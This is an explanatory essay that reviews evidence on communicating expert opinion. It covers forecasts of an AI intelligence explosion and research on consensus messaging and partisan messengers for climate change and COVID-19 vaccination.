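Experts disagree most about what happens next, and the published forecasts are hard to compare because they describe different events. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, from the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk advocacy group, cites a large 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Cunningham and colleagues quote two more recent forecasts, one from a METR survey and one from Clark.

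| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Automated research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years | 53% thought it at least 50% likely |
| Experts, August 2025 | Growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) triples by 2029 | median 20% |
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | median 8% |
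| Jack Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor unaided | 60% |

An average of these figures would be meaningless because they are forecasts of different events. Clark's event could happen without an explosion if limits on computing power kept the successors from arriving quickly. The 2023 definition assumes AI has already automated most research and development, so a respondent could call an explosion likely while thinking such automation is a long way off. Wording alone also changes the answers a great deal. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but even odds that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey.

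Experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about a few quantities that nobody has measured well. One is the return to research, which reflects whether research gets harder faster than AI can add researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from historical data that put it between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, progress would keep speeding up at any value above 1 and fade at any value below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of about 1, partly because companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets.

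The other big question is whether computing power would limit acceleration. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether experiments will. Cunningham and colleagues add that a shortage of good data or quickly diminishing returns could also stop the loop. Better data from the companies could narrow these factual disagreements.

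### What experts would have governments do

Experts come closest to agreeing on policies that would collect more information. Almost all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured measures based on transparency. CSET's analysts recommend better access to company data, and Chan and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and independent auditors inside AI companies. Experts disagree about proposals to restrict development. The interviewees were split on red lines, thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some thought nobody could enforce them, and others thought any threshold set early would hold back useful work or look foolish later. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limits on how fast capabilities may grow, but warn that a government could abuse such powers to favour one company.

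A proper count of AI researchers' views would carry less weight on policy than on the facts. Researchers know more than other people about how AI systems work, but whether to accept slower medical progress in exchange for more safety is a question of values. Mixing policy with the facts in a consensus message would also make people who dislike the policy more likely to reject the evidence.

### What a list of names can show

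People will probably cite Chan and colleagues' paper in public debate as proof that "leading experts agree". Its author list is impressive and spans rival companies as well as universities, but like an open letter, it names only people who said yes. If 1,000 of a field's 20,000 researchers sign a letter, the other 19,000 may have disagreed, had doubts about a single paragraph, or never received it. Readers can learn that at least 1,000 people support the text, but not what share of the field does.

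People also join such efforts through their networks. Six of the 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, also co-authored the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks, published by the British government. Citing both documents as separate verdicts would count those six twice. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is sceptical about current AI systems, is not one of the 22. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit their employers. A list like this may be useful as a coalition, but it can't supply the figure for expert agreement in a consensus message.

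A paper with many authors also combines several claims. The 22 endorsed an account of the evidence, a judgement that an explosion is possible and a set of policies. A journalist who writes that they "agree" should specify which of these they agree on. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, a qualification that headlines tend to omit.

### Admitting uncertainty

Communicators often leave such phrases out because they fear that audiences will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested this with 5,780 people. Participants read a figure on a subject such as global warming or immigration, and some were also told, in numbers or in words, how uncertain it was. People noticed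 the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty came in words.

Telling people that experts disagree seems to do more harm than giving them error ranges or probabilities. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compared experiments and found that error ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects or none, whereas reports of disagreement tended to have negative ones. Hiding the disagreement to win belief would be dishonest, and on AI it would also fail, because the dissenters are prominent and easy to find.

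The better response is to state exactly what the experts disagree about. People who hear only that "experts are divided on AI acceleration" may conclude that experts disagree about everything, including whether AI systems have improved. These experiments mostly report average effects, so they don't show whether Republicans and Democrats react the same way.

### Correcting an overclaim

A small change in wording can be enough to correct a claim about expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks specialists about the future of AI. One question asked panellists to predict what share of their fellow members would say, in 2030, that a scenario of rapid progress best matched the state of AI. The institute reported the answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. Commenters under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*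 on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the panel had not been asked for a probability. The institute then kept the number but rewrote the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The same repair works on a sentence that could easily appear in coverage of the September papers: "Experts agree that AI is now building itself and that an intelligence explosion is only a few years away." Nobody has counted the experts, "building itself" turns a share of the work into the whole of it, and the forecast is the point on which they disagree most. A true version takes more words:

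Leading AI companies report that AI systems now do a growing share of their research. Nine researchers who modelled the effect in September 2026 estimated that it was still too weak to keep AI progress speeding up on its own. Experts disagree about whether the effect will become strong enough.

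## Telling people what experts agree on

Communicators who can accurately state what experts think still need to know how telling people will affect them. Climate researchers have tested this in dozens of trials. In most, participants read that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, then answer questions about what scientists think, what they themselves believe and what they want done. These messages fairly consistently persuade people a little, but the evidence that they narrow the partisan gap is much weaker.

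### The gateway belief model

Most people underestimate how far climate scientists agree. According to the gateway belief model, correcting that estimate changes people's own beliefs, and through them their support for action. The model has three links:

- A consensus message raises people's estimate of the share of scientists who agree.
- The higher estimate makes them more inclined to believe that warming is happening and that humans cause it, and to worry about it.
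- Those beliefs, and especially the worry, increase their support for action.

People who can't check the physics can still reason that a claim is probably right if nearly everyone who can check it accepts it. The model's originators also argue that learning that climate scientists agree threatens a conservative's identity less than an argument about climate policy would, because it changes her view of scientists and not of her own side. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz used similar reasoning for the opposite purpose, advising that scientific uncertainty be kept at the centre of the debate because people's views would shift if they came to think the science was settled.

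In *The gateway belief model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) tested the whole chain by surveying 6,301 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, education, politics and other respects. To hide the survey's purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. They told half the participants they would see a statement picked at random from a large database, but showed all of them the 97% message. The other half sorted words. After some questions about a Star Wars film, everyone answered the climate questions again.

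The evidence for the first link is strong. People who saw the message raised their estimate of scientific agreement by an average of 16.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points among those who didn't. Participants were assigned at random, so the message must have caused nearly all of that difference. But some may have just repeated a number they had read minutes earlier. In the 2015 experiment that introduced the model, nearly a third of the people who saw the message answered exactly 97%. A preprint, *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, addresses this concern and concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions.

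The message had much smaller effects on the later links in the model. On a seven-point scale, belief that humans cause warming rose by 0.27 among people who saw the message and by 0.07 among the others, a difference of 0.20. The difference was 0.13 for belief that warming is happening, 0.10 for worry, and 0.08 for support for public action, the last link. That last difference is a little over 1% of the scale's length.

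Van der Linden and colleagues also estimated how strongly each step predicts the next. They used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that gives each link a coefficient. A coefficient of 0.2 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the earlier variable goes with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in the later one. The coefficient from the message to perceived agreement was 0.40, and the total effect of perceived agreement on support for action was 0.10. Multiplying the two gives the message's effect on support, 0.04. Worry predicted support much better (0.20) than either belief about the climate did (0.03 and 0.04).

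However, only the message was randomly assigned. The coefficients after the first link show that people who raised their estimate of scientific agreement also tended to raise their other answers. The higher estimate may have caused this, but some people may also be more willing to change any answer after reading a message. The comparison between the two groups doesn't assume that the higher estimate caused the other changes, so it is a better guide to what a campaign would achieve.

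### How far the effect carries

Other trials also show a sizeable shift in perceived agreement and a small shift in belief. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and vaccination. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which limits the scope for choosing a method that gives a flattering result. One exposure to a consensus message raised perceived agreement by 0.55 and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12, about a fifth as much. The results for climate change and GM food were very similar, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion.

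*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) pooled 20 American samples with 19,200 participants. Most of the outcomes were beliefs, perceptions of risk or support for policies. Consensus messages had an average effect of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). That estimate came from a larger synthesis, *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021), which covered 76 experiments and 76,033 people and included messages about emotion, morality, religion and the economy. The average effect across all messages was 0.08, and no kind of message did reliably better. Support for policies moved less than belief in climate change. Messages designed to create doubt had a stronger effect than those designed to increase belief.

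Most of the research comes from the United States and a few other rich countries. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* extended it to 10,527 people on six continents. One group saw the usual 97% message, a second saw that message plus the statement that 88% of climate experts regard climate change as a crisis, and a third saw neither. The table below shows the effects of the usual message beside those from the American trial.

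The 2019 figures appear twice because van der Linden and colleagues calculated d differently. They divided the difference between the groups by the spread of the changes between people's first and second answers. Most people change their answers little, so that spread is small and d is large. The second column uses the same differences divided by the spread of the answers themselves, which is the definition in the opening section and is closer to the method of the 27-country test.

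| Outcome | American trial, as published | American trial, recalculated | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On this common basis, the trials found nearly the same effects on belief and worry. The message raised perceived agreement less in the 27 countries, probably because participants there already estimated expert agreement at 85% on average, compared with about 67% in the American trial. The 27-country samples were recruited online and weren't representative, and 68% of participants had a university degree. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.10 to 0.12 is a shift of roughly 5 or 6 percentage points,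 and 0.02 to 0.05 is a shift of roughly 1 to 3.

The statement about a crisis added nothing to belief, worry or support for action. Participants had already guessed that 84% of experts saw a crisis, so they learned little from the true figure of 88%. Adding a more alarming judgement to a consensus message will probably have little effect if the audience already assumes that experts are alarmed.

Whether consensus messages raise support for action depends partly on how large an effect has to be to count. In *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found a significant increase. Van der Linden, the model's lead originator, was a co-author. The researchers on the 27-country test found weak evidence against a direct effect on support. Both results are consistent with an effect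 that exists but is too small to matter much for any particular policy. The question in both the American and the 27-country trials was also easy to agree with, because it asked whether people should do more or less about climate change and didn't mention a tax or a regulation.

The effects also fade, at least in part. The 27-country team cites experiments in which perceived agreement was still higher days or weeks after a single message. But in an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov, people who had raised their estimate of the probability that humans cause climate change were back near their original estimate six months later. Repeating the message may help people who keep hearing the opposite, but it should help less and less once they know the figure.

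Vaccine researchers disagree about whether telling people what experts agree on changes their support for vaccination or their behavior. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports experiments in which a consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by about 10 percentage points, but the researchers found no causal evidence that perceiving more agreement increases support for vaccination. In a Czech trial, however, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) told people how many doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, and vaccination rose by a few percentage points and stayed higher for months. This result may not carry over to a remote subject such as the climate or AI research, because doctors give vaccine advice in person and patients can act on it with one appointment.

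### The dispute over the founding experiment

For several years it was unclear whether consensus messages affected anything beyond perceived agreement. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalysed data from the 2015 experiment, which had 1,104 participants in eleven groups. Ten groups saw some version of the 97% message, and the eleventh read unrelated news. Afterwards, people who had seen the message estimated scientific agreement 12.8 points higher than those who had not. On scales from 0 to 100, the two sets differed by only 1.3 points on whether climate change is happening and by about 2.5 points each on its human cause, worry and support for action. None of these smaller differences was statistically significant.

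The original paper had made this hard to see. For every question except the one about scientific agreement, it reported before-and-after averages that combined people who saw the message with people who didn't. Kahan argued that the links after the first were therefore correlations and didn't show an effect of the message.

The originators replied that Kahan had compared only the answers people gave after the message. When they compared how much each person's answers had changed, they found effects on worry and on belief in a human cause, but not clearly on belief that climate change is happening. They also pointed out that an indirect effect can exist even when the total effect is too small to detect. That is statistically correct, but it doesn't help a communicator, who needs a total effect large enough to matter.

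Kahan was right about the reporting, but the experiment was too small to show that the message had no effect. If its eleven groups were equal in size, only about 100 people did not see the message. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations either way, twice the size of the effects that later trials found on belief. The 2019 trial, with 3,151 people in its comparison group, found small effects on every outcome, which largely settles the question of whether the message changes anything besides perceived agreement.

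One of Kahan's criticisms still applies to the 2019 trial. Participants were told to assume that warming is happening before they answered the question about human causes. Someone who rejects warming altogether can therefore move toward "mostly human" without changing what she believes. The message had its largest effect on belief on this question, so part of that effect may come from people reasoning about a hypothetical.

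### Does perceived agreement come first?

In surveys, people who think scientists agree about climate change are much more likely to accept it themselves. In the gateway model, perceiving that agreement leads people to accept climate change, but Kerr and Wilson objected that the order could be the reverse. A person who accepts climate change, perhaps because her party's leaders do, might then assume that most scientists accept it too.

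To test the order of events, researchers ask the same people the same questions at two or more times. They then check whether earlier estimates of scientific agreement predict later belief, after accounting for earlier belief, and whether earlier belief predicts later estimates. The model's originators replied to Kerr and Wilson with this kind of analysis and found that perceived agreement did predict later belief. But this method can't rule out that something else, such as a year of news coverage, changed both answers.

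Experiments are a better test because the researcher controls what comes first. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), Kerr and Wilson gave psychology students information about the scientific consensus on climate change and GM food. Messages reporting high agreement raised the students' own agreement with the scientists on both subjects, and the rise in perceived agreement accounted for the change. So perceived agreement can change belief. Outside experiments, people's beliefs probably also often affect how much agreement they perceive, which would explain why the link looks so strong in surveys and so weak in trials. Communicators should not use the survey correlation to predict what a message will do.

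### Persuasion without depolarization

Van der Linden and colleagues found that the message raised estimates of scientific agreement more among conservatives, Republicans and people who doubted global warming than among others. Before the message, conservatives had estimated agreement at 62% and liberals at 76%, so conservatives had more to learn. This result applies only to beliefs about what scientists think, though people often cite it as evidence that consensus messages depolarize. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how much they changed their views on whether warming is happening, whether humans cause it, how worrying it is and what people should do. Through its effect on perceived agreement, the message changed conservatives' views on those questions slightly more, but the estimated difference was about 0.01 standard deviations or less.

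Pooling more trials doesn't reveal a narrowing either. Rode, Dent and Ditto estimated the effect on climate attitudes separately for each political group:

| | Consensus messages (95% confidence interval) | All other climate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.13) | 0.08 |
| Moderates | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.14) | 0.09 |
| Liberals | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.16) | 0.08 |

If these estimates were exact, a consensus message would slightly widen the gap, because liberals moved 0.05 more than conservatives. The confidence interval for that difference runs from liberals moving 0.12 more to conservatives moving 0.03 more, so the data are consistent with a modest widening, no change or a very small narrowing. Rode and colleagues acknowledge that 20 samples give them little power to detect differences between groups.

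The 27-country test also found that right-leaning people and people with less trust in climate scientists revised their estimates of scientific agreement more, because they had started further from the truth. People on the right were still a little more resistant to the message. A left-leaning person who starts with an estimate of 75% is likely to move further than a right-leaning person who starts at the same figure. The researchers describe consensus messages as "non-polarizing", which the evidence supports much better than "depolarizing".

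### Irritation and backlash

A message that fails to narrow the gap can still be worth sending, unless it drives some people away. Psychologists use the term reactance for the anger and counterarguing that attempts at persuasion can provoke. Rode, Dent and Ditto recount a dispute about whether consensus messages cause it. In 2019 Ma and colleagues reported that the messages caused reactance among people who doubted climate change, especially Republicans and independents, and that this reactance was associated with lower support for climate policy. Van der Linden and colleagues disputed the finding, although their own data showed that conservatives considered the messages more manipulative than liberals did. In 2021 Chinn and Hart again found reactance, mostly among Republicans. The originators replied that the political difference was small.

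In the pooled results, conservatives who read a consensus message were on average slightly more accepting of climate change than conservatives who didn't, though the estimate barely differs from zero. Consensus messages also did about as well with conservatives as other climate messages did. Some conservatives probably resent being told what scientists think, but on average this resentment doesn't outweigh the effect of the information.

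Kahan points to experiments that did find backlash, including one by Cook and Lewandowsky in which American supporters of free markets responded negatively to consensus information. A later experiment that Cook and Lewandowsky both worked on, with a larger American sample, didn't reproduce the result. Backlash could still occur among a few people with strong commitments, which averages would hide, but there is little support for expecting it in general.

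### When researchers ask first

In many of these trials, people answered climate questions both before and after the message. Outside surveys, people usually aren't asked for their opinions before they read the news, so Chinn and Hart compared people who had answered the questions beforehand with people who hadn't. In the second group, they found no significant effect of the message on climate beliefs and attitudes.

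This could mean that the earlier questions create part of the effect. A participant who remembers writing 60% and then reads 97% may realize that the researchers want to see whether she will revise her answer, and revise it to please them. But asking first also lets researchers detect smaller shifts, because they can account for the wide differences in people's initial views of climate change.

Both explanations probably hold to some degree. As a rule of thumb, an experiment that doesn't measure the outcome beforehand needs about 16/d² people per group to reliably detect an effect of d standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400. Many consensus trials have had far fewer, so we can learn little from their non-significant results. The 27-country test had about 3,500 people per group. Researchers asked participants beforehand about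 scientific agreement but not about their own climate beliefs, and still found small effects on those beliefs. So the effects don't depend on asking people the same belief question twice, though the earlier question about scientists could have alerted participants to the study's purpose.

Asking people for their views before showing them a message doesn't always make the message look more effective. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, which concerned medical cannabis for chronic pain, found that the earlier questions influenced how people responded, but in many cases participants moved away from the message. People in all three groups became less convinced that cannabis works, including those who had read an unrelated message. Researchers testing a message about AI would learn most by asking a random half of the participants for their views beforehand,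 with enough people in each half to detect an effect of 0.1.

Nearly all these trials take place on a screen, with participants who have agreed to read what the researchers show them. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested the message on people's doorsteps, which is much closer to how a campaign might work. Research assistants had brief scripted conversations about climate change with 158 American residents, and the researchers report a shift in beliefs. But the sample is too small to estimate precisely the small effects found elsewhere or to compare the parties reliably.

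### Do people already know?

Kahan also questioned whether consensus messages tell people anything new. In *They’ve already gotten the memo!*, a post from his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, he argues that Republicans and Democrats alike already know what climate scientists think. On this view, misunderstanding of expert opinion doesn't explain the partisan divide, and a campaign that repeats the 97% figure corrects an error few people make. He also expects such campaigns to make polarization worse, because real campaigns carry partisan associations that a sentence in a survey lacks.

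How many people seem to know what climate scientists agree on depends on how precise an answer a poll requires. Rode and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 58% of Americans said that most scientists think global warming is happening, but only about 20% knew that more than 90% of climate scientists think humans are causing it. Many people therefore know that most scientists agree, but not how strong the agreement is. The 14-point difference between conservatives and liberals in the 2019 trial suggests that conservatives underestimate the agreement more, though even the average conservative in that trial thought that a clear majority of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming.

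Kahan's conclusion about polarization still holds after this correction. In the 2019 trial, raising people's estimates of expert agreement by about 16 points raised their belief that humans cause climate change by 0.20 on a seven-point scale. At the same rate, raising conservatives' estimate by 14 points to match liberals' would raise their belief by about 0.17, less than 3% of the length of the scale. In Pew's figures, the parties are 54 points apart on whether humans cause climate change. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but ignorance of expert agreement can explain only a small part of that divide.

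His prediction that real campaigns polarize is harder to check, because the trials test a neutral sentence from a researcher. American conservatives may often have heard the 97% figure from Democratic politicians, and the trials can't show how the same sentence works when a politician delivers it. Opponents can also attack the claim of agreement directly, and *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports that this largely cancels the claim's effect.

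### What agreement tells people about the experts

Very high agreement among scientists may mean that capable people reached the truth independently, or that a biased field is repeating its own prejudices. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested how Americans weigh these explanations. They asked people to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief and judged how skilled and how biased the scientists were. The researchers gave 847 of the 2,545 participants no other information.

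In that group, belief rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for each additional point of agreement, or about 12 points between an evenly split field and a near-unanimous one. The increase was broadly similar for both parties. As agreement rose, people rated the scientists as more skilled but also more biased. Inferences about the scientists, mainly about their skill, accounted for 45% of the total effect on belief. The share was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so its size is uncertain.

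About a quarter of participants lowered their belief as the stated level of expert agreement rose from 50% to 99%. When it rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of them responded negatively. Some may have found near-unanimity suspicious. But a two-point change should hardly affect belief, and if people's answers vary slightly each time they move a slider, about half the small changes will be downward. The 54% is therefore weak evidence of backlash, and the quarter who moved down over the whole range is more meaningful.

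The researchers gave some of the other participants a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science. This raised belief by an average of 2.4 points beyond the effect of the agreement figure. Participants who read it also rated the scientists who accept climate change as more skilled. A paragraph about the institutions that limit bias in climate science had less effect on belief, and neither paragraph changed perceived bias much. People seem to give more weight to how scientists know something than to assurances that scientists are honest.

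### A consensus message about AI acceleration

These results suggest modest expectations for consensus messages about AI. Even on climate, where almost all experts agree and the public underestimates how much, a consensus message shifts belief by around 0.1. Nobody can honestly announce a 97% consensus on AI acceleration. A proper survey might find a modest majority in agreement and many experts unable to judge.

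The effect of publishing such a result would depend on what people had guessed. Someone who thought that only 30% of AI researchers believed their tools were speeding up research would have reason to take the claim more seriously, while someone who had assumed that nearly all of them did should become less sure. Publishing it might therefore lower average belief while making the public's view more accurate, and an honest communicator has to accept that. Pollsters should therefore first ask people what share of experts they think agree. If the public's estimate is already about right, a consensus message has little to correct.

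The statement should also leave out policy, for the reasons given in the previous section. Landrum and Slater collect the wording of earlier messages, including one that said 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe and another that said 90% agree that parents should have to vaccinate their children. For AI, "most researchers surveyed say AI tools have sped up their work" resembles the first message, while "most researchers want a slowdown" is a policy claim, like the second.

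Audiences will also judge the experts themselves, and they could see agreement among AI company researchers as a sign of shared financial interests. That is another reason to report the views of academics and company staff separately. The result with the paragraph on climate science suggests adding a sentence or two about how the experts know, such as that researchers timed the same tasks with and without AI tools, if they did.

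The lack of a depolarizing effect matters less for AI than for climate change because Republicans and Democrats still hold similar views on the risks of AI. A message that moves both parties equally keeps their views close, provided neither party's leaders have adopted it as their own.

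## Messengers from the audience's own side

Consensus messages depend on people trusting experts, and some audiences trust other people more. When Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican from South Carolina, first entered Congress, all he knew about climate change was that Al Gore wanted action on it. As he recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, "that was the end of the inquiry for me." Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee helped change his mind, and he later developed climate advertisements for other Republicans.

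Researchers have tested whether speakers like Inglis can persuade people who would dismiss the same words from a Democrat. In several trials these speakers shifted opinions, usually slightly. Some of the trials recruited members of only one party, so they can't show whether the gap between the parties narrowed.

### Why the speaker's side might matter

People tend to like members of their own group and to suspect them less of bias. Wallace and Wegener (2023), in *A test of vaccine endorsement by political in- versus out-group sources*, asked unvaccinated Americans to imagine that a public figure was urging people to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Participants were more willing to get it when the figure came from their own party. How much they liked him helped explain the difference. Among Republicans, how biased they thought he was also helped explain it. His perceived expertise and honesty explained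 nothing further once the researchers accounted for those two ratings.

A speaker can also show people what their group expects of them as good Republicans or good Democrats, without giving any reasons. Party leaders do this best, because few others can plausibly speak for the whole party.

Another advantage of a counter-stereotypical messenger is surprise, since listeners can't attribute the message to the usual party line. *Counter-stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues* (Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that such messages also make people think harder about what they hear.

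These explanations favour different speakers. Few Republican politicians talked about the climate as Inglis did, so he is surprising but a poor guide to what the party expects. A party leader is a good guide, but his position stops being surprising once the party adopts it. A pastor or a neighbour shares the audience's identity without speaking for a party. The difference matters when evidence is still ambiguous, because a surprising speaker may prompt people to examine it, while a leader's position lets them make up their minds without doing so.

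### Endorsements aimed at Republicans

In spring 2021, Pink, Chu and colleagues tested endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines on 1,480 Republicans. Some saw an endorsement from Trump, others saw one from President Biden, and a control group saw none. Among the unvaccinated, those who saw Trump's endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw Biden's.

The 7% increase is relative. The researchers measured intention on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two groups differed by 0.028, which is less than 3 points on a 100-point scale. For that to be a 7% increase, the groups must have averaged about 0.40 and 0.43. If the standard deviation was around 0.35, which is plausible for such a scale, the standardized effect was about 0.08, similar to the effect of a consensus message on belief in climate change.

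Statistically, the effect was mediated by what participants thought Republican politicians wanted them to do. James Druckman, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that respondents followed the Republican cues "because they would do what they were told." As with the gateway belief model, this explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the message but not these beliefs. The explanation does fit the idea that a leader signals what the group expects.

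Pink and colleagues also found that Republicans who saw Biden's message had more negative attitudes toward the vaccine and said they would be less likely to encourage others to get it. A Democratic president promoting a vaccine to Republicans could therefore do worse than staying silent.

*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared a political speaker with an expert. A much-publicized focus group had suggested that the expert would do better. Frank Luntz, the strategist who in 2002 had advised stressing doubt about climate science, ran the group with Tom Frieden, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Republicans in the group responded well to five facts from an expert and insisted that Trump would not persuade them.

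The researchers recruited 387 Trump voters online who weren't yet fully vaccinated. Some watched Trump recommend the vaccine in a Fox News interview, some listened to Frieden present his five facts, and the rest saw no video. When asked whether they intended to get fully vaccinated, 35% of the no-video group answered "no", compared with 34% of the Frieden group and 24% of the Trump group. People in focus groups can misjudge what would persuade them.

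Robertson and colleagues describe Trump's viewers as 85% more likely to answer "yes" as opposed to "no". The 85% compares the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers in the two groups. If the control group had 100 people saying "yes" for every 100 saying "no", Trump's viewers would have had 185 for every 100, a shift from 50% to 65% among those who had made up their minds. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.85 figure runs from 1.01 to 3.40, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. When the researchers left out 50 people who had already received one dose, the interval widened slightly and included 1, which would mean no effect.

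The trial is also weak evidence that Trump was more effective than Frieden, the expert. Frieden's ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.12 that includes Trump's 1.85. Trump took credit for the vaccine in his video while Frieden listed facts, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message.

Other trials suggest that the speaker's party sometimes matters little. *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites earlier work in which neither Trump's endorsement nor the World Health Organization's changed Republicans' intentions. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* tested several recommenders on conservatives who were neither Black nor Latino. Trump did better than the Pope and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert. But the estimates for Trump and the Obamas were almost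 identical, and he did about as well as the football player Tom Brady.

### An advertisement with Trump

All these trials measured what people said they would do, but Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations. They had surveyed unvaccinated Republicans in spring 2021 and found that 39% had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice on the vaccine, against 16% for the scientific community. By late summer, confidence in their own doctors had fallen from 35% to 23%, while confidence in Trump held at 40%.

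The researchers made a 27-second video that opened with a Fox 13 newsreader in Utah saying that Trump was urging all Americans to get vaccinated. It then showed Trump recommending the vaccine in a Fox News interview and a picture of his daughter Ivanka getting hers. YouTube viewers had to watch five seconds before they could skip the video, so even those who skipped it heard the main point.

Larsen and colleagues chose 2,168 counties where fewer than half of residents were fully vaccinated and the population was below one million. They randomly assigned half to receive the advertisement in October 2021. Dropping counties that reported no vaccination data left 1,014 treated counties and 1,018 control counties. The campaign cost about $99,000 and reached 6.1 million people, who saw the video 1.9 times on average. Google's software placed it on the Fox News channel far more often than on any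 other.

The researchers estimated the effect by comparing the change in first doses in the treated counties with the change in the other counties over the same period. Treated counties had an average of 103 extra vaccinations each, or about 104,000 in total. The campaign therefore spent less than a dollar on advertising for each additional vaccination.

The standard error of the estimate is 79 vaccinations, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to about 257 more. Larsen and colleagues report a one-tailed p-value of 0.097, so if the advertisement had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least this high about one time in ten. A two-tailed test, which also includes equally large decreases, would give about 0.19. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a p-value of 0.097 does not mean there is a 90% probability that the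 advertisement worked.

The researchers justify the one-tailed test by saying that they had no reason to think the video could reduce vaccination, and that running the trial would otherwise have been unethical. They also say their county-level data probably gave them too little statistical power for a two-tailed test. But other experiments had found that Trump's endorsement put Democrats off, and Democrats use YouTube too, so a fall in these counties was possible, though unlikely. The researchers also departed from their preregistered plan by adding a control for faster growth in larger counties, which they did not realize they needed until after the campaign ended. They explain the change and publish the planned analyses in a supplement. The abstract of the later journal version, *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, gives the one-tailed p-value and drops the working paper's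 claim of cost-effectiveness.

The advertisement probably raised vaccination somewhat, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimate implies that about one viewer in 60 got vaccinated because of a short video that many people skipped. That looks high, given that Larsen and colleagues cite an analysis of field experiments on political campaigning that found an average effect of zero. Even if the true effect were a tenth of the estimate, each extra vaccination would still have cost only about $9.

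The trial can't show whether the partisan gap narrowed, because the data count vaccinations by county and not by party. The effect was clearer in counties where Trump had won less than 70% of the vote, with 260 extra vaccinations per county. In counties where he had won more, the researchers could not detect any effect. People in the counties that backed him most strongly may have been the hardest to persuade to get vaccinated, or the people who responded to the advertisement may not have been his strongest supporters.

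### Conservative speakers on climate change

Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021) used videos of four speakers in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*: Inglis; Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian at Texas Tech University; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank. The speakers said that humans are warming the Earth, and each drew on personal experience. Keys, for example, talked about military bases threatened by rising seas.

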